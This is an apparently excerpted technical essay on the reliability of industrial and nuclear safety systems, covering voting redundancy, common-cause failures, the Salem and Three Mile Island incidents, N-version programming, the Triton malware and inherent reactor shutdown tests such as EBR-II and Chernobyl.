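A channel that loses power trips at once, so technicians notice the failure. If a pressure sensor sticks at a normal reading, nobody finds out until the next test or accident. The probability of failure on demand depends mainly on these hidden failures. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand estimate its average from the rate λ at which one channel develops hidden dangerous failures and the time τ between tests.

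The chance that a single channel fails between two tests is about λτ. On average the failure happens halfway through the interval and stays hidden until the next test, so the average probability of failure on demand is λτ/2.

One-out-of-two voting fails only if both channels are dead. The probability of this is about (λt)² at time t after a test, and it averages (λτ)²/3 over the test interval τ. Two-out-of-three voting fails if any two channels are dead. There are three possible pairs, so the average probability is three times as large, or (λτ)². Two-out-of-four voting fails if any three channels are dead. There are four possible sets of three, each with an average probability of (λτ)³/4, for a total of (λτ)³.

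These formulas hold when λτ is small, the channels are identical and fail independently, and technicians test them all at the same time and leave them as good as new. For example, if λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one hidden failure per channel in 114 years, and technicians test the channels once a year, the interval τ is 8,760 hours and λτ is 0.00876.

| Voting | Formula | If channels fail independently | If 5% of failures have a common cause |
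|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | λτ/2 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |
| One out of two | (λτ)²/3 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two out of two | λτ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 8.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Two out of three | (λτ)² | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two out of four | (λτ)³ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

A single channel fails once in about 230 demands. If the channels fail independently, two-out-of-three voting fails once in 13,000 demands and two-out-of-four voting once in 1.5 million.

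The last column uses the beta-factor model, which splits the failure rate into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a common-cause part, βλ. A common cause disables every channel, so for this part the system behaves like a single channel and contributes βλτ/2 = 0.05 × 0.00876 / 2 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. For two-out-of-three voting, the independent part adds only 0.7 × 10⁻⁴, so common causes account for about three-quarters of the total. With common causes included, two-out-of-four voting fails about once in 4,600 demands, about 330 times as often as without them.

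Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, writes the same result in terms of p, a single channel's probability of failure on demand. With one-out-of-two voting, the system's probability of failure on demand is about (4/3)p² + βp. When p is small the first term is negligible, so adding channels can reduce the probability of failure by a factor of at most 1/β. If β is 5 per cent, that limit is 20, however many channels are added.

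The model is crude, because a real common cause might disable two channels out of four and leave the other two able to trip. The PDS method, a Norwegian way of calculating the reliability of safety systems, therefore adds a factor that depends on the voting rule. *Use of the PDS method for railway applications*, by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, applies the method to railways.

Repairs can matter as much as hidden failures. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair of channels with the same λ and yearly tests, and a repair time of one month. If the plant keeps running with both channels disconnected during that month, the repairs add 1.5 × 10⁻³ to the probability of failure, 57 times as much as independent hidden failures do. If the working channel stays in service, the repairs add 3.7 × 10⁻⁵.

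### How common are common causes?

Designers usually cannot measure β for a new system, so they take it from a handbook or a checklist. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues compared such values with experience on six oil and gas installations. They read about 12,000 maintenance notifications, discussed failures with the staff, and identified those that shared a cause.

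| Equipment | β in the 2013 handbook | β suggested by the study |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 5% | 11% |
| Gas and fire detectors | 7% | 15% |
| Pressure, level, temperature and flow sensors | 6% | 15% |

With a β of 15 per cent, the two-out-of-three system above has a probability of failure on demand of 7.1 × 10⁻⁴. That is only six times better than a single channel, compared with 57 times better if the channels were independent.

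The values are averages over very different installations, which ranged from having no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups to having many. The study also relied on reviewers' judgement about which failures to group together. But the old handbook values were weaker evidence, since they came mostly from expert opinion and the nuclear industry. Hauge and colleagues concluded that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic.

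Siemens engineers recently used a β of 10 per cent in a safety calculation for a factory robot and called that value conservative (Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*). Every value the offshore study suggested is higher. Factory electronics may well have a lower β than valves exposed to sea air, but the offshore results are a reason to check the 10 per cent figure.

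### Keeping channels apart

The simplest remedy is to keep duplicate equipment physically separate. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks around some cables and set the sealing foam on fire. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables. Cables for duplicate equipment ran close together, so Unit 1 lost its emergency core cooling systems, and operators had to keep the core covered with other pumps. In 1980 the NRC required older plants to separate their duplicate shutdown equipment, for example with a wall that resists fire for three hours, or with 20 feet (6 metres) of clear space plus fire detectors and automatic extinguishers.

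Electrical separation keeps a short circuit or voltage surge in one channel from reaching the others. Wherever channels exchange votes, the link carries the signal but blocks electrical faults. The NRC's *Instrumentation and Control Systems*, a training text on a Mitsubishi reactor design for the American market, describes four protection trains, each with its own sensors. Each train sends its vote to the other three over isolated data links.

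Distance and isolation do not help against maintenance errors. A technician who calibrates four sensors on the same morning with the same faulty gauge will make the same error four times. Testing the channels at different times makes this less likely and also shortens the time a common cause stays hidden. In the two-out-of-three example, a yearly test of all three channels leaves a common cause undiscovered for six months on average. If the plant instead tests one channel every four months and checks the others whenever it finds a fault, the average falls to two months, and the common-cause part of the probability falls from 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.7 × 10⁻⁴.

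### Keeping protection apart from control

In American law, the separation of protection from control is based on IEEE 279, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It defines a protection system as everything from the sensors to the input terminals of the devices that carry out the protective action. In *Changes to Paragraph (h) of 10 CFR Part 50.55a, "Codes and Standards"*, Travers (1998) asked the NRC's commissioners to adopt the standard's successor, IEEE 603, which keeps the same basic criteria and adds guidance for digital systems. New plants had to follow the new standard, while existing plants could continue to use the old one.

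Many plants share some sensors between the protection and control systems. In a Westinghouse reactor, the control system takes its pressure reading from one of the protection channels, through a device that stops faults in the control system from reaching that channel. Suppose the channel's sensor fails and reads too low. The control system then turns on the heaters in the pressuriser, and the real pressure rises. The same failure has caused the dangerous rise in pressure and stopped that channel from voting for a high-pressure trip.

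If a fault disables one of three channels, the other two can still trip the reactor, but not if one of them has a hidden failure. With four channels, the remaining three can trip it even if one more fails. IEEE 279 requires this extra margin wherever a single fault can both create the need for a trip and disable a channel. The control system does not use coolant flow measurements, so three flow sensors in each loop are enough.

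Separating software is harder. In Mitsubishi's design, the control and protection systems have separate controllers and power supplies, but both use the same make of digital controller, so one software flaw could disable them together.

For some machines, the protection system cannot avoid relying on the control system. Ding and colleagues built a work cell for a humanoid robot. If a person crosses a light curtain (a row of light beams), a safety controller tells the robot to stop. A normal factory robot would then lose power, but a humanoid robot without power would fall over and might hurt someone. It has to stop while standing, which requires its balance software. Ding and colleagues could use established safety standards to assess the chain from the light curtain to the stop command, but not the robot's response. The software that receives the command runs on the robot's own computer,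 which is not safety-rated. If the balance software is the problem, the stop may not work.

### Two failed trips at Salem

At Salem Unit 1, a Westinghouse reactor in New Jersey, automatic trip signals went only to the undervoltage coils, which open the two trip breakers when de-energised. The manual trip switch also energised the shunt coils.

On 22 February 1983, during start-up, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. An operator happened to press the manual trip switch at almost the same moment, and the rods fell. The crew did not realise that the automatic trip had failed.

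Three days later, while the plant was starting up, the same kind of signal went out and both breakers stayed closed again. This time an operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds after the signal. Investigators then found the earlier failure in the records.

The reactor was at low power both times, so the failures were less dangerous than they would have been at full power. The NRC's *Issue 75*, the agency's record of how it dealt with the case, warns that a failure to scram could rupture the reactor's coolant system or distort emergency cooling valves, and that the core could then melt.

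The cause was excessive wear in the undervoltage devices after improper maintenance. Both breakers used the same device and had been maintained in the same way, so they failed together. If each breaker had failed independently once in 1,000 demands, both would have failed together once in a million. Instead, both failed together twice in four days. In 1977, 1979 and 1981, the NRC had warned plant owners about closely related problems.

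The manual trip worked because it used a different coil, the shunt coil. If the automatic signal had also gone to that coil, the reactor would probably have tripped without operator action. In July 1983 the NRC ordered plants with Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox reactors to make this connection. All owners had to separately test the two ways of opening a breaker, show that equipment worked after maintenance before relying on it again, and keep the manufacturers' instructions up to date. The NRC also required a review of any unplanned trip before restart and told owners to check breakers with undervoltage devices in other safety systems.

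### A second way to shut down

A plant should expect some disturbances during its lifetime, such as the loss of the normal feedwater pumps. If one of these happens and the rods do not go in, the NRC calls it an anticipated transient without scram. The agency and the industry had argued about this for more than a decade when Salem occurred, and in 1984 the NRC issued a rule, 10 CFR 50.62. It requires equipment that differs from the normal trip system:

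- All pressurised-water reactors need a separate automatic way to start the backup feedwater supply and trip the turbine.
- Pressurised-water reactors made by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox also need a second automatic way to cut the power to the control rods.
- Boiling-water reactors need a second way to release the air pressure that keeps the rods from going in. They also need a system that injects boron and an automatic trip of the pumps that drive water through the core.

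Westinghouse reactors did not need a second way to drop the rods because analyses showed that their coolant systems could survive the rise in pressure as long as the turbine tripped and the backup feedwater started quickly. The rule also allows the second system to share the first system's sensors, since it requires different equipment only from the sensor output onwards.

Newer plants rely on software for protection, so their designers have to assume that one flaw could disable all four channels. For this case, the AP1000, a later Westinghouse reactor, has a diverse actuation system with its own sensors and with hardware and software that differ from those of the main protection system. It monitors a few signs of trouble, such as a very low water level in the steam generators or high temperature in the coolant leaving the core. It drops the rods by cutting the supply from the generators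 that feed the rod drives, so it does not need the trip breakers. It can also start emergency cooling. Operators have manual controls wired directly to the equipment, bypassing the computers.

The AP1000's diverse system is needed only when the main system has failed, so its designers put more weight on avoiding spurious trips. Its automatic part acts only if both of its channels vote to trip, and it needs power to act. Either choice would be poor for a main protection system.

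Mitsubishi went further and made its backup analogue and hard-wired, with no software, so a software flaw in the digital systems cannot affect it. GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 7* (2025) describes a small boiling-water reactor with a primary protection system and a diverse one, in different safety classes. A third system, in a lower class, provides anticipatory trips. All three are separate from the reactor's control system.

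### Diversity in software

A mistake in a program is there from the start, unlike the wear in Salem's breakers, and it affects every channel that runs the program. If four channels with identical software receive the same unusual input and it triggers the mistake, they will all fail, and voting will not help.

In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Several teams write the same program independently, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority result. If the versions fail independently, three versions that each fail once in 1,000 demands would give a wrong majority about three times in a million demands.

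Independence would also reduce the amount of testing needed. To be 95 per cent confident that a program fails less than once in 100,000 demands, testers need to run it about 300,000 times without a failure. Supporters hoped that voting would let designers combine several programs that had each passed far fewer tests.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in 1984 and published the results in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, which called for it to read simulated radar signals and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately, and each version had to pass its own set of 200 test cases, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on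 a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already run several million test cases.

Six of the individual programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Most were more reliable than their authors had estimated.

But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their average rate of 0.07 per cent, this would have happened on about 170 inputs at most. On some inputs eight versions failed at once, which would be almost impossible with independent failures, even in a million tries. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

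The students had probably not copied each other, since many of the faults were in unrelated parts of their programs. Some inputs were harder to handle, and different mistakes made the programs fail on the same ones. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

#### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading supporter of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the classroom programmers had used a casual process with too little testing, and that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In their own experiment, with six versions in six programming languages, only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical.

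Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that this count did not address the question. Voting fails when versions fail on the same input, whether or not their faults are identical, and the UCLA group had not published the data needed to test for that. The group had also run only 1,000 simulated inputs, and a program as good as the average one in Knight and Leveson's experiment would fail less than once in 1,000 inputs.

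A later NASA project gives better evidence. It also found that the versions did not fail independently. It involved 20 versions from four universities, used a development method close to the UCLA group's, and included one of the critics, John Kelly. The table uses figures from Knight and Leveson's reply, and its last column is calculated from the average failure rate of a single version.

| Experiment | Versions | One version, failures per million inputs | Three versions voting, failures per million | Three versions voting, if independent |
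|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 700 | 40 | About 1.5 |
| NASA | 20 | 6,000 | 200 | About 110 |
| Kelly, UCLA | 18 | 270,000 | 200,000 | About 180,000 |

Voting reduced failures by a factor of about 17 in Knight and Leveson's experiment and 30 in NASA's. If the versions had failed independently, the factors would have been about 470 and 55. In Kelly's earlier experiment, the individual versions were so poor that voting hardly helped. That experiment used only 100 inputs, which may have been chosen to be difficult.

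One of the critics' objections matters more for protection systems than for other software. They argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of versions make the same mistake, while Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever a majority failed in any way. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. This is true for an aircraft's flight controls, but a railway can safely stop its trains. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signalling around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the results differed. Diversity then fails to protect trains only when both programs wrongly agree that it is safe to proceed.

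That still leaves the worst case, in which both programs miss a danger and the trains keep running. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, so comparing them cannot reveal the error. Diversity can be useful, but multiplying the two programs' failure rates would wrongly assume that they fail independently.

Cost used to be another objection, because writing N versions takes about N times as much work. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are trying the method again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. The lower cost does not remove the problem that Knight and Leveson found, and versions from one model may share more mistakes than versions from separate people.

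### Triton

All the calculations above assume that failures are accidental. In 2017 investigators found malware, later known as Triton, in the controllers that ran the protection system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Each controller had three processors that voted two out of three.

The intruders had reached a computer that engineers used to program the controllers, which let them change the controllers' software. A physical key switch that can block such changes was set to allow them. Voting gave no protection because all three processors receive the same program. The attack is a deliberate common-cause failure, and a β estimated from maintenance records cannot account for it.

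The intruders apparently made a mistake, and in August 2017 a check between the processors failed. The controllers went into their safe state and shut down part of the plant. A similar shutdown in June had looked like an ordinary fault. Security companies made the attack public that December, and the United States later blamed a Russian state research institute.

If the malware had worked as intended, it could have disabled protection while the plant appeared to run normally. The safety controllers and the plant's control system were separate devices, but the intruders could reach both over the network. Keeping safety controllers off shared networks and leaving the key in its locked position would have made the attack much harder. A hard-wired backup like Mitsubishi's has no software for an intruder to change.

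## Reactors that shut down by physics alone

Even a hard-wired backup needs working sensors, cables and rods. Designers can also choose fuel, coolant and core shape so that the chain reaction weakens when the core gets too hot. This is called inherent shutdown, because the physics of the core lowers the power without sensors, logic or moving rods. Core physics can also raise the power, as extra steam did at Chernobyl in 1986, where the emergency rods probably raised it further.

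### Reactivity feedback

Reactivity measures how the number of neutrons changes from one generation to the next. If 1,000 neutrons lead to 1,001 in the next generation, reactivity is about +0.001 and power rises. Power is steady when reactivity is zero.

In uranium fuel, about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons come out late, emitted by the radioactive fragments seconds after the fission. While reactivity is below this share, the chain reaction cannot grow without the late neutrons, so power changes slowly enough for control rods to keep up. Above it, the reaction no longer needs them, and power can multiply many times in a second. Engineers call this threshold one dollar, so a reactivity of 0.001 is about 15 cents.

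Heat changes reactivity in several ways, one of which is Doppler broadening. Most of the uranium in the fuel is uranium-238, which captures neutrons of certain speeds and usually does not split. When the fuel gets hotter, its atoms vibrate faster and can capture neutrons over a wider range of speeds, which leaves fewer neutrons to cause fission. The effect acts almost at once because it depends on the temperature of the fuel itself.

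The coolant's density also matters. In a pressurised-water reactor, the water slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more easily than fast ones. As the water heats up, it becomes less dense and slows fewer neutrons, so power falls. In reactors that use fast neutrons, the expansion of the core's metal parts is also important because it moves the fuel slightly apart and lets more neutrons escape.

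The power coefficient combines all these effects into one number, the change in reactivity for a given rise in power. If it is negative, a rise in power lowers reactivity, which counteracts the rise. But the same feedback adds reactivity when the core cools.

### Inherent, passive and active

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, defined "inherent" and "passive" safety in *Safety Related Terms for Advanced Nuclear Plants* (1991). Safety is inherent only when the choice of materials or design removes a hazard altogether. A passive system still has to protect against a hazard, but needs little or no outside help to do so. The IAEA sorts passive systems into categories from A, the most passive, to D.

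| Category | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | No signal, outside power, moving parts or moving fluid | Metal cladding that contains the fuel |
| B | A moving fluid | Coolant that circulates because hot fluid rises |
| C | Moving parts, but no signal | A relief valve that a spring holds shut |
| D | A signal to start it, then stored energy or gravity | Control rods that fall after a trip signal |

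An ordinary pump that needs a motor and a start signal is active. The trip in a Westinghouse reactor belongs in category D because gravity moves the rods but sensors and logic have to release them, whereas reactivity feedback works without sensors or logic.

### EBR-II

Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) was a small reactor in Idaho that used fast neutrons, metal fuel and liquid sodium as coolant. It produced 62.5 MW of heat and about 20 MW of electricity. On 3 April 1986 its staff twice cut off its cooling at full power and let it shut down by physics alone. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes how they did it.

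The first test simulated a complete loss of mains power. The crew switched off the pumps that drive sodium through the core and those that carry heat towards the steam generator. A small auxiliary pump ran on a battery. As the flow fell, the sodium in the core got hotter, the core expanded and the power dropped. Temperatures peaked after about 90 seconds and then fell.

The test team bypassed the normal trips for loss of flow, but added a special high-temperature trip that needed two of four channels to agree. It also cut the power to the motors that move the control rods, because its analysis showed that a rod moving out by mistake could easily overpower the feedback. The rods could still drop in. The team was more careful than a popular account by INL, the Idaho National Laboratory, suggests, since that account describes operators taking the reactor's shutdown systems out of service.

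How quickly the pumps stopped made a large difference to the predicted peak temperature of the hottest fuel cladding. The table gives this temperature, with an allowance for uncertainty, for three loss-of-flow tests from full power.

| Time for the pumps to stop | Predicted peak |
|---|---|
| 600 s | 604 °C |
| 300 s | 672 °C |
| 95 s | 802 °C |

The normal limit for an expected fault was 715 °C. Before the 95-second test, the team heated fuel in furnaces and tested one assembly in the reactor until it failed, to show that the fuel could tolerate a short time above the limit. To make the pumps take 95 seconds to stop, new controls kept each one connected to its spinning motor-generator set, whose momentum kept the pump turning for longer. If the pumps had stopped much faster at high power, the reactor would have needed a trip to stay within its limits.

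In the second test the main pumps kept running, but the crew stopped the flow that carries heat away from the sodium pool and prevented the backup coolers from opening. This time the normal trips stayed in service, and none was needed. As the pool warmed, the sodium entering the core got hotter and the power fell to almost nothing. The temperature at the top of the core also fell.

A simplified balance gives a good idea of why both tests ended so mildly:

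feedback = −A(P − 1) − B(P/F − 1) − C × ΔT

P is power and F is coolant flow, both as a share of their full value, and ΔT is the rise in the temperature of the sodium entering the core. A is the part of the feedback that depends on power alone, mostly through the fuel's temperature. B is the part that depends on power divided by flow, which sets how much the sodium heats up as it passes through the core. The reactor settles where the feedback is zero.

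Planchon and colleagues give A + B as 0.30 dollars, and C as 0.004 dollars per °F, or 0.0072 per °C. In the second test F stayed at 1, so P falls to zero when ΔT reaches 0.30 ÷ 0.0072, or about 42 °C.

In the loss-of-flow test, P and F both became small. If ΔT is ignored, the balance gives P/F = 1 + A/B. B accounted for at least 85 per cent of EBR-II's 0.30 dollars, so P/F settles at about 1.18 or less, and the sodium heats up at most about 18 per cent more than at full power. If A and B were equal, it would heat up twice as much as at full power.

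This kind of shutdown is easier with metal fuel than with oxide fuel. Metal conducts heat well, so metal fuel runs only a little hotter than the sodium around it and cools little when power falls. Uranium oxide, the fuel in most reactors, conducts heat badly and runs much hotter. When power falls, oxide fuel cools a great deal, which weakens Doppler broadening and adds reactivity. The coolant then has to get hotter to offset the added reactivity. Strong Doppler feedback therefore makes this kind of shutdown harder, although it helps in a sudden power surge.

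### Gas-cooled reactors

The HTR-PM at Shidaowan, in Shandong, China, has two reactors, each designed for 250 MW of heat. They are cooled by helium and fuelled by 6 cm graphite balls, each containing thousands of coated uranium particles. In August and September 2023, engineers from Tsinghua University cut the power to the helium circulators and feedwater pumps while each reactor was running at 200 MW. According to Duckett, in *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test*, the temperature rose to around 900 °C (the limit for the fuel particles is 1,620 °C). It then dropped and levelled off, and the engineers monitored it for 50 hours.

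The Tsinghua team called this the first proof of inherent safety on a commercial scale. But *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, from GRS, Germany's reactor safety research organisation, points out that the loss of cooling also triggered a scram, which inserted the rods. The tests are therefore good evidence that decay heat can leave the core without pumps, but weak evidence that the reactor would shut down without its rods.

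GRS also objects to the label, noting that the IAEA advised against calling a whole reactor "inherently safe" because a design can exclude one accident and still be open to others. In the HTR-PM, the steam generator is at a higher pressure than the helium, so a broken tube could let water into the core, which would raise reactivity and corrode the graphite. The designers put the steam generator lower than the core and gave operators a way to isolate it. Air could also damage the graphite, though GRS considers a large early inflow unlikely because it would take two leaks at once.

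Japan ran a test that the HTR-PM did not, using its High-Temperature Engineering Test Reactor (HTTR), a 30 MW helium-cooled reactor with fuel in graphite blocks. On 27 March 2024, with the reactor at full power, the operators stopped all the helium circulators and kept the control rods out. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) reports that power fell to nearly zero within 15 minutes and that the fuel stayed below its 1,600 °C limit.

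About 14 hours later the chain reaction restarted. The core had cooled, which added reactivity, and some of the xenon, a gas from fission that absorbs neutrons, had decayed. Power rose briefly and then settled at about 1.2 per cent of full power, or 360 kW. The fuel stabilised at around 800 °C. The reactor was stable but still running, and somebody would have to insert the rods to stop it.

One cooling system, which removes heat from the outside of the reactor vessel, also stayed on during the full-power test. JAEA has tested losing that system and the circulators together only at 9 MW, 30 per cent of full power.

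### Chernobyl

The Soviet RBMK reactor used graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry heat away. Because the graphite slowed the neutrons, the water affected the chain reaction mainly by absorbing them. If more water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons than the water had, and power rose, which made more steam. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, so the change in reactivity for each extra per cent of steam is called the void coefficient.

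The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, explains that this coefficient changed as the reactor operated. With fresh fuel, losing all the coolant would have reduced reactivity by 2 dollars. After the reactor had burned fuel for some time and its operators had removed extra neutron absorbers, as the designers allowed, the same loss would have added 4 to 5 dollars. The design documents gave the coefficient as negative.

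Doppler broadening worked against the steam effect and outweighed it at high power. Below about 20 per cent of full power, the steam effect was stronger and the reactor became prone to sudden power surges, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*.

Early on 26 April 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's Unit 4 were preparing to test whether a turbine could power some of the coolant pumps while it slowed down. They planned to run the reactor at 700 MW of heat. Power dropped unexpectedly to 30 MW, and the crew could raise it only to 200 MW, about 6 per cent of full power. Xenon had built up and was absorbing neutrons, so they had to pull nearly all the control rods out of the core. The water entering the core was close to boiling.

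Each rod had a length of graphite below its neutron-absorbing section. With a rod fully withdrawn, the graphite was in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod moved down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel before the absorber reached it. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity near the bottom rose. The core was so large that its upper and lower halves were behaving almost like separate reactors, and power could surge in the lower half alone.

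The rods were also slow, taking 18 seconds to go all the way in, compared with about two in a pressurised-water reactor. If they moved at a constant speed, the graphite would have taken about three seconds to push out the lowest 1.25 metres of water.

Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, gives this sequence from the plant's records. An operator pressed the emergency trip button at 01:23:40. At 01:23:43, power was above 530 MW and alarms signalled that it was rising too fast. The log then records severe shocks and rods stopping before they reached the bottom.

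The timing fits the rod effect but doesn't prove it. The IAEA concluded that nobody knows for certain what started the surge. It thought the slowing pumps had probably caused some extra steam, and that the added effect of the rods was probably decisive. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, disputed the IAEA's account of the pumps in Nuclear Engineering International, noting that the flow fell by only 10 per cent in 36 seconds. He had a stake in the answer because a Soviet court had sent him to prison for his part in the accident.

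### What INSAG-7 changed

The advisory group's first report, in September 1986, relied on what Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna. The experts blamed the operators almost entirely and did not mention the flaw in the rods. Two later Soviet investigations led the group to revise several of its findings.

| Action by the operators | 1986 report | INSAG-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 MW | Against the rules | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
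| Blocking the emergency cooling | Against the rules | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval; did not affect the accident |
| Blocking the trip that follows the loss of both turbines | Would have saved the reactor | Procedures required it at low power; the trip might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Leaving too few rods in the core | Against the rules | Against the rules, but more dangerous than the operators knew |

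The last row concerns the operating reactivity margin, which measures how much control remains in the core as a number of rods. The minimum was 15 rods. Operators thought the limit was there to help them keep the power evenly spread, and did not know that a low margin made the void coefficient more positive. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to do so. The protection system did not use the margin.

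Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had noticed the rod effect in 1983. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised changes, but made none.

INSAG-7 still called critical actions by the operators "most ill judged", and was harshest about their decision to change the test on the spot when they knew the reactor was not in the planned condition. It also found that the rods were so far out that they would have worked badly in an emergency even without the graphite flaw. But most of the criticism shifted to the reactor's design and to the organisations that had known about its problems.

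After the accident, Soviet engineers added up to 90 fixed absorbers to each core to make the void coefficient less positive, sped up the rods, and put the margin on a display in the control room. Bypassing the emergency protection now took two keys, whereas operators could previously do it by connecting a wire between two terminals.

### How far physics can replace a trip

Doppler broadening needs no power supply or maintenance, nobody can bypass it with a piece of wire, and it cannot stick as the breakers at Salem did. For faults that develop faster than control rods can move, it may be the only thing that acts in time.

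But feedback depends on what is in the core, which changes. The RBMK's void coefficient went from negative to positive because of used fuel and missing absorbers, while its basic design stayed the same. A test at one plant is therefore weak evidence about another plant with different fuel, or about the same plant later in its life. For this reason, EBR-II's staff re-measured the feedback just before their final tests.

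The same feedback that lowers power when the core heats up raises it when the core cools. If a steam pipe breaks in a pressurised-water reactor, the steam generators draw off too much heat, the coolant gets colder and reactivity rises. The plant then needs control rods and boron to counter the rise.

Designers also accept a much lower power density to get a core that stays safe without outside action. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* puts the HTR-PM's power density at 3.2 MW per cubic metre, about a thirtieth of a pressurised-water reactor's. This makes the plant large for the electricity it produces, and the HTR-PM's developers estimated that its power cost about 20 per cent more. Mass production may close some of that gap, but the developers have not yet shown that it does.

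Planchon and colleagues suggested reversing the usual order, so that feedback would handle expected equipment failures and the trip system would become a much simpler backup. American regulations have not gone that far. The NRC's general design criteria require feedback that tends to counteract a rapid rise in reactivity while the reactor is producing power. They also require an automatic protection system and two independent means of controlling reactivity, one of which must use control rods.

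The AP1000 is designed to cool itself for 72 hours after an accident without operators or mains electricity. Its first American units started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. Its passive cooling is mostly category D, because valves have to open on a signal. The NRC's training text describes a trip system with four redundant divisions and two-out-of-four voting. Starting the passive heat-removal system also trips the reactor.

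NuScale claims that its small pressurised-water reactor, which the NRC certified in 2023, can shut down and stay cool indefinitely without operators, electricity or added water. The reactor still has sensors, voting logic and rods that fall when the current stops. In one unlikely case, with the most effective rod stuck out of the core, the water could eventually cool enough for the chain reaction to restart at low power. Under NRC rules, a reactor should stay shut down even then. The agency granted an exemption after analysis showed that the fuel would remain within its limits.

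## When operators override an automatic safety system: Three Mile Island

Control rods and core physics can stop the chain reaction, but neither removes decay heat, so a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down correctly. On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania shut down automatically and its emergency cooling started, both as designed. Operators then cut that cooling by more than 90%, and much of the core melted.

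### The first hours

The reactor, a pressurised-water design by Babcock & Wilcox, was at 97 per cent power when the pumps feeding its steam generators stopped. The coolant got hotter, its pressure rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened to let steam out. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. Most of the times below come from the chronology in the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), an instruction the agency sent to plant owners eight days after the accident.

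| Time after the pumps stopped (about 04:00) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | The turbine trips |
| 3 to 6 seconds | The relief valve opens at 2,255 psi (155 bar) |
| 8 to 12 seconds | The reactor trips on high pressure and the rods fall |
| 12 to 15 seconds | Pressure is low enough for the valve to close, but it stays open |
| 2 minutes | High-pressure injection starts automatically at 1,600 psi (110 bar) and pumps in about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute |
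| 4½ minutes | Operators stop one injection pump and cut the flow to under 100 gallons (380 litres) a minute |
| 6 minutes | Water in the reactor system starts to boil |
| 1 hour 14 minutes | Operators stop two of the four main coolant pumps, which are shaking badly |
| 1 hour 41 minutes | They stop the other two |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | They close a second valve in line with the stuck one, which ends the leak |
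| 3 hours 20 minutes | They turn injection back up, but only for 18 minutes |

The operators could not undo the reactor trip. American standards require a protective action, once started, to run to completion, and the control rods needed only about two seconds to drop into the core. Restarting the chain reaction would have taken a series of deliberate steps.

The operators were able to undo the safety injection because its pumps had to run for hours to do their job, and the control room could slow or stop them at any point. A timer like the one that delays a reset in Westinghouse plants would not have prevented this, because it would have run out before anyone touched the pumps. According to the NRC's *Reactor Scram Followed by a Safety Injection at Three Mile Island*, the agency's first notice of the accident, all the emergency cooling equipment had started and worked properly before someone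 shut off the injection by hand.

In the first 100 minutes the system lost about 32,000 gallons (121,000 litres) of water, more than a third of its total, at an average of 320 gallons a minute. Full injection would have supplied water at about three times that rate, but the reduced flow replaced less than a third of the loss. The operators caused some of the loss themselves by draining water through the letdown line to lower the water level.

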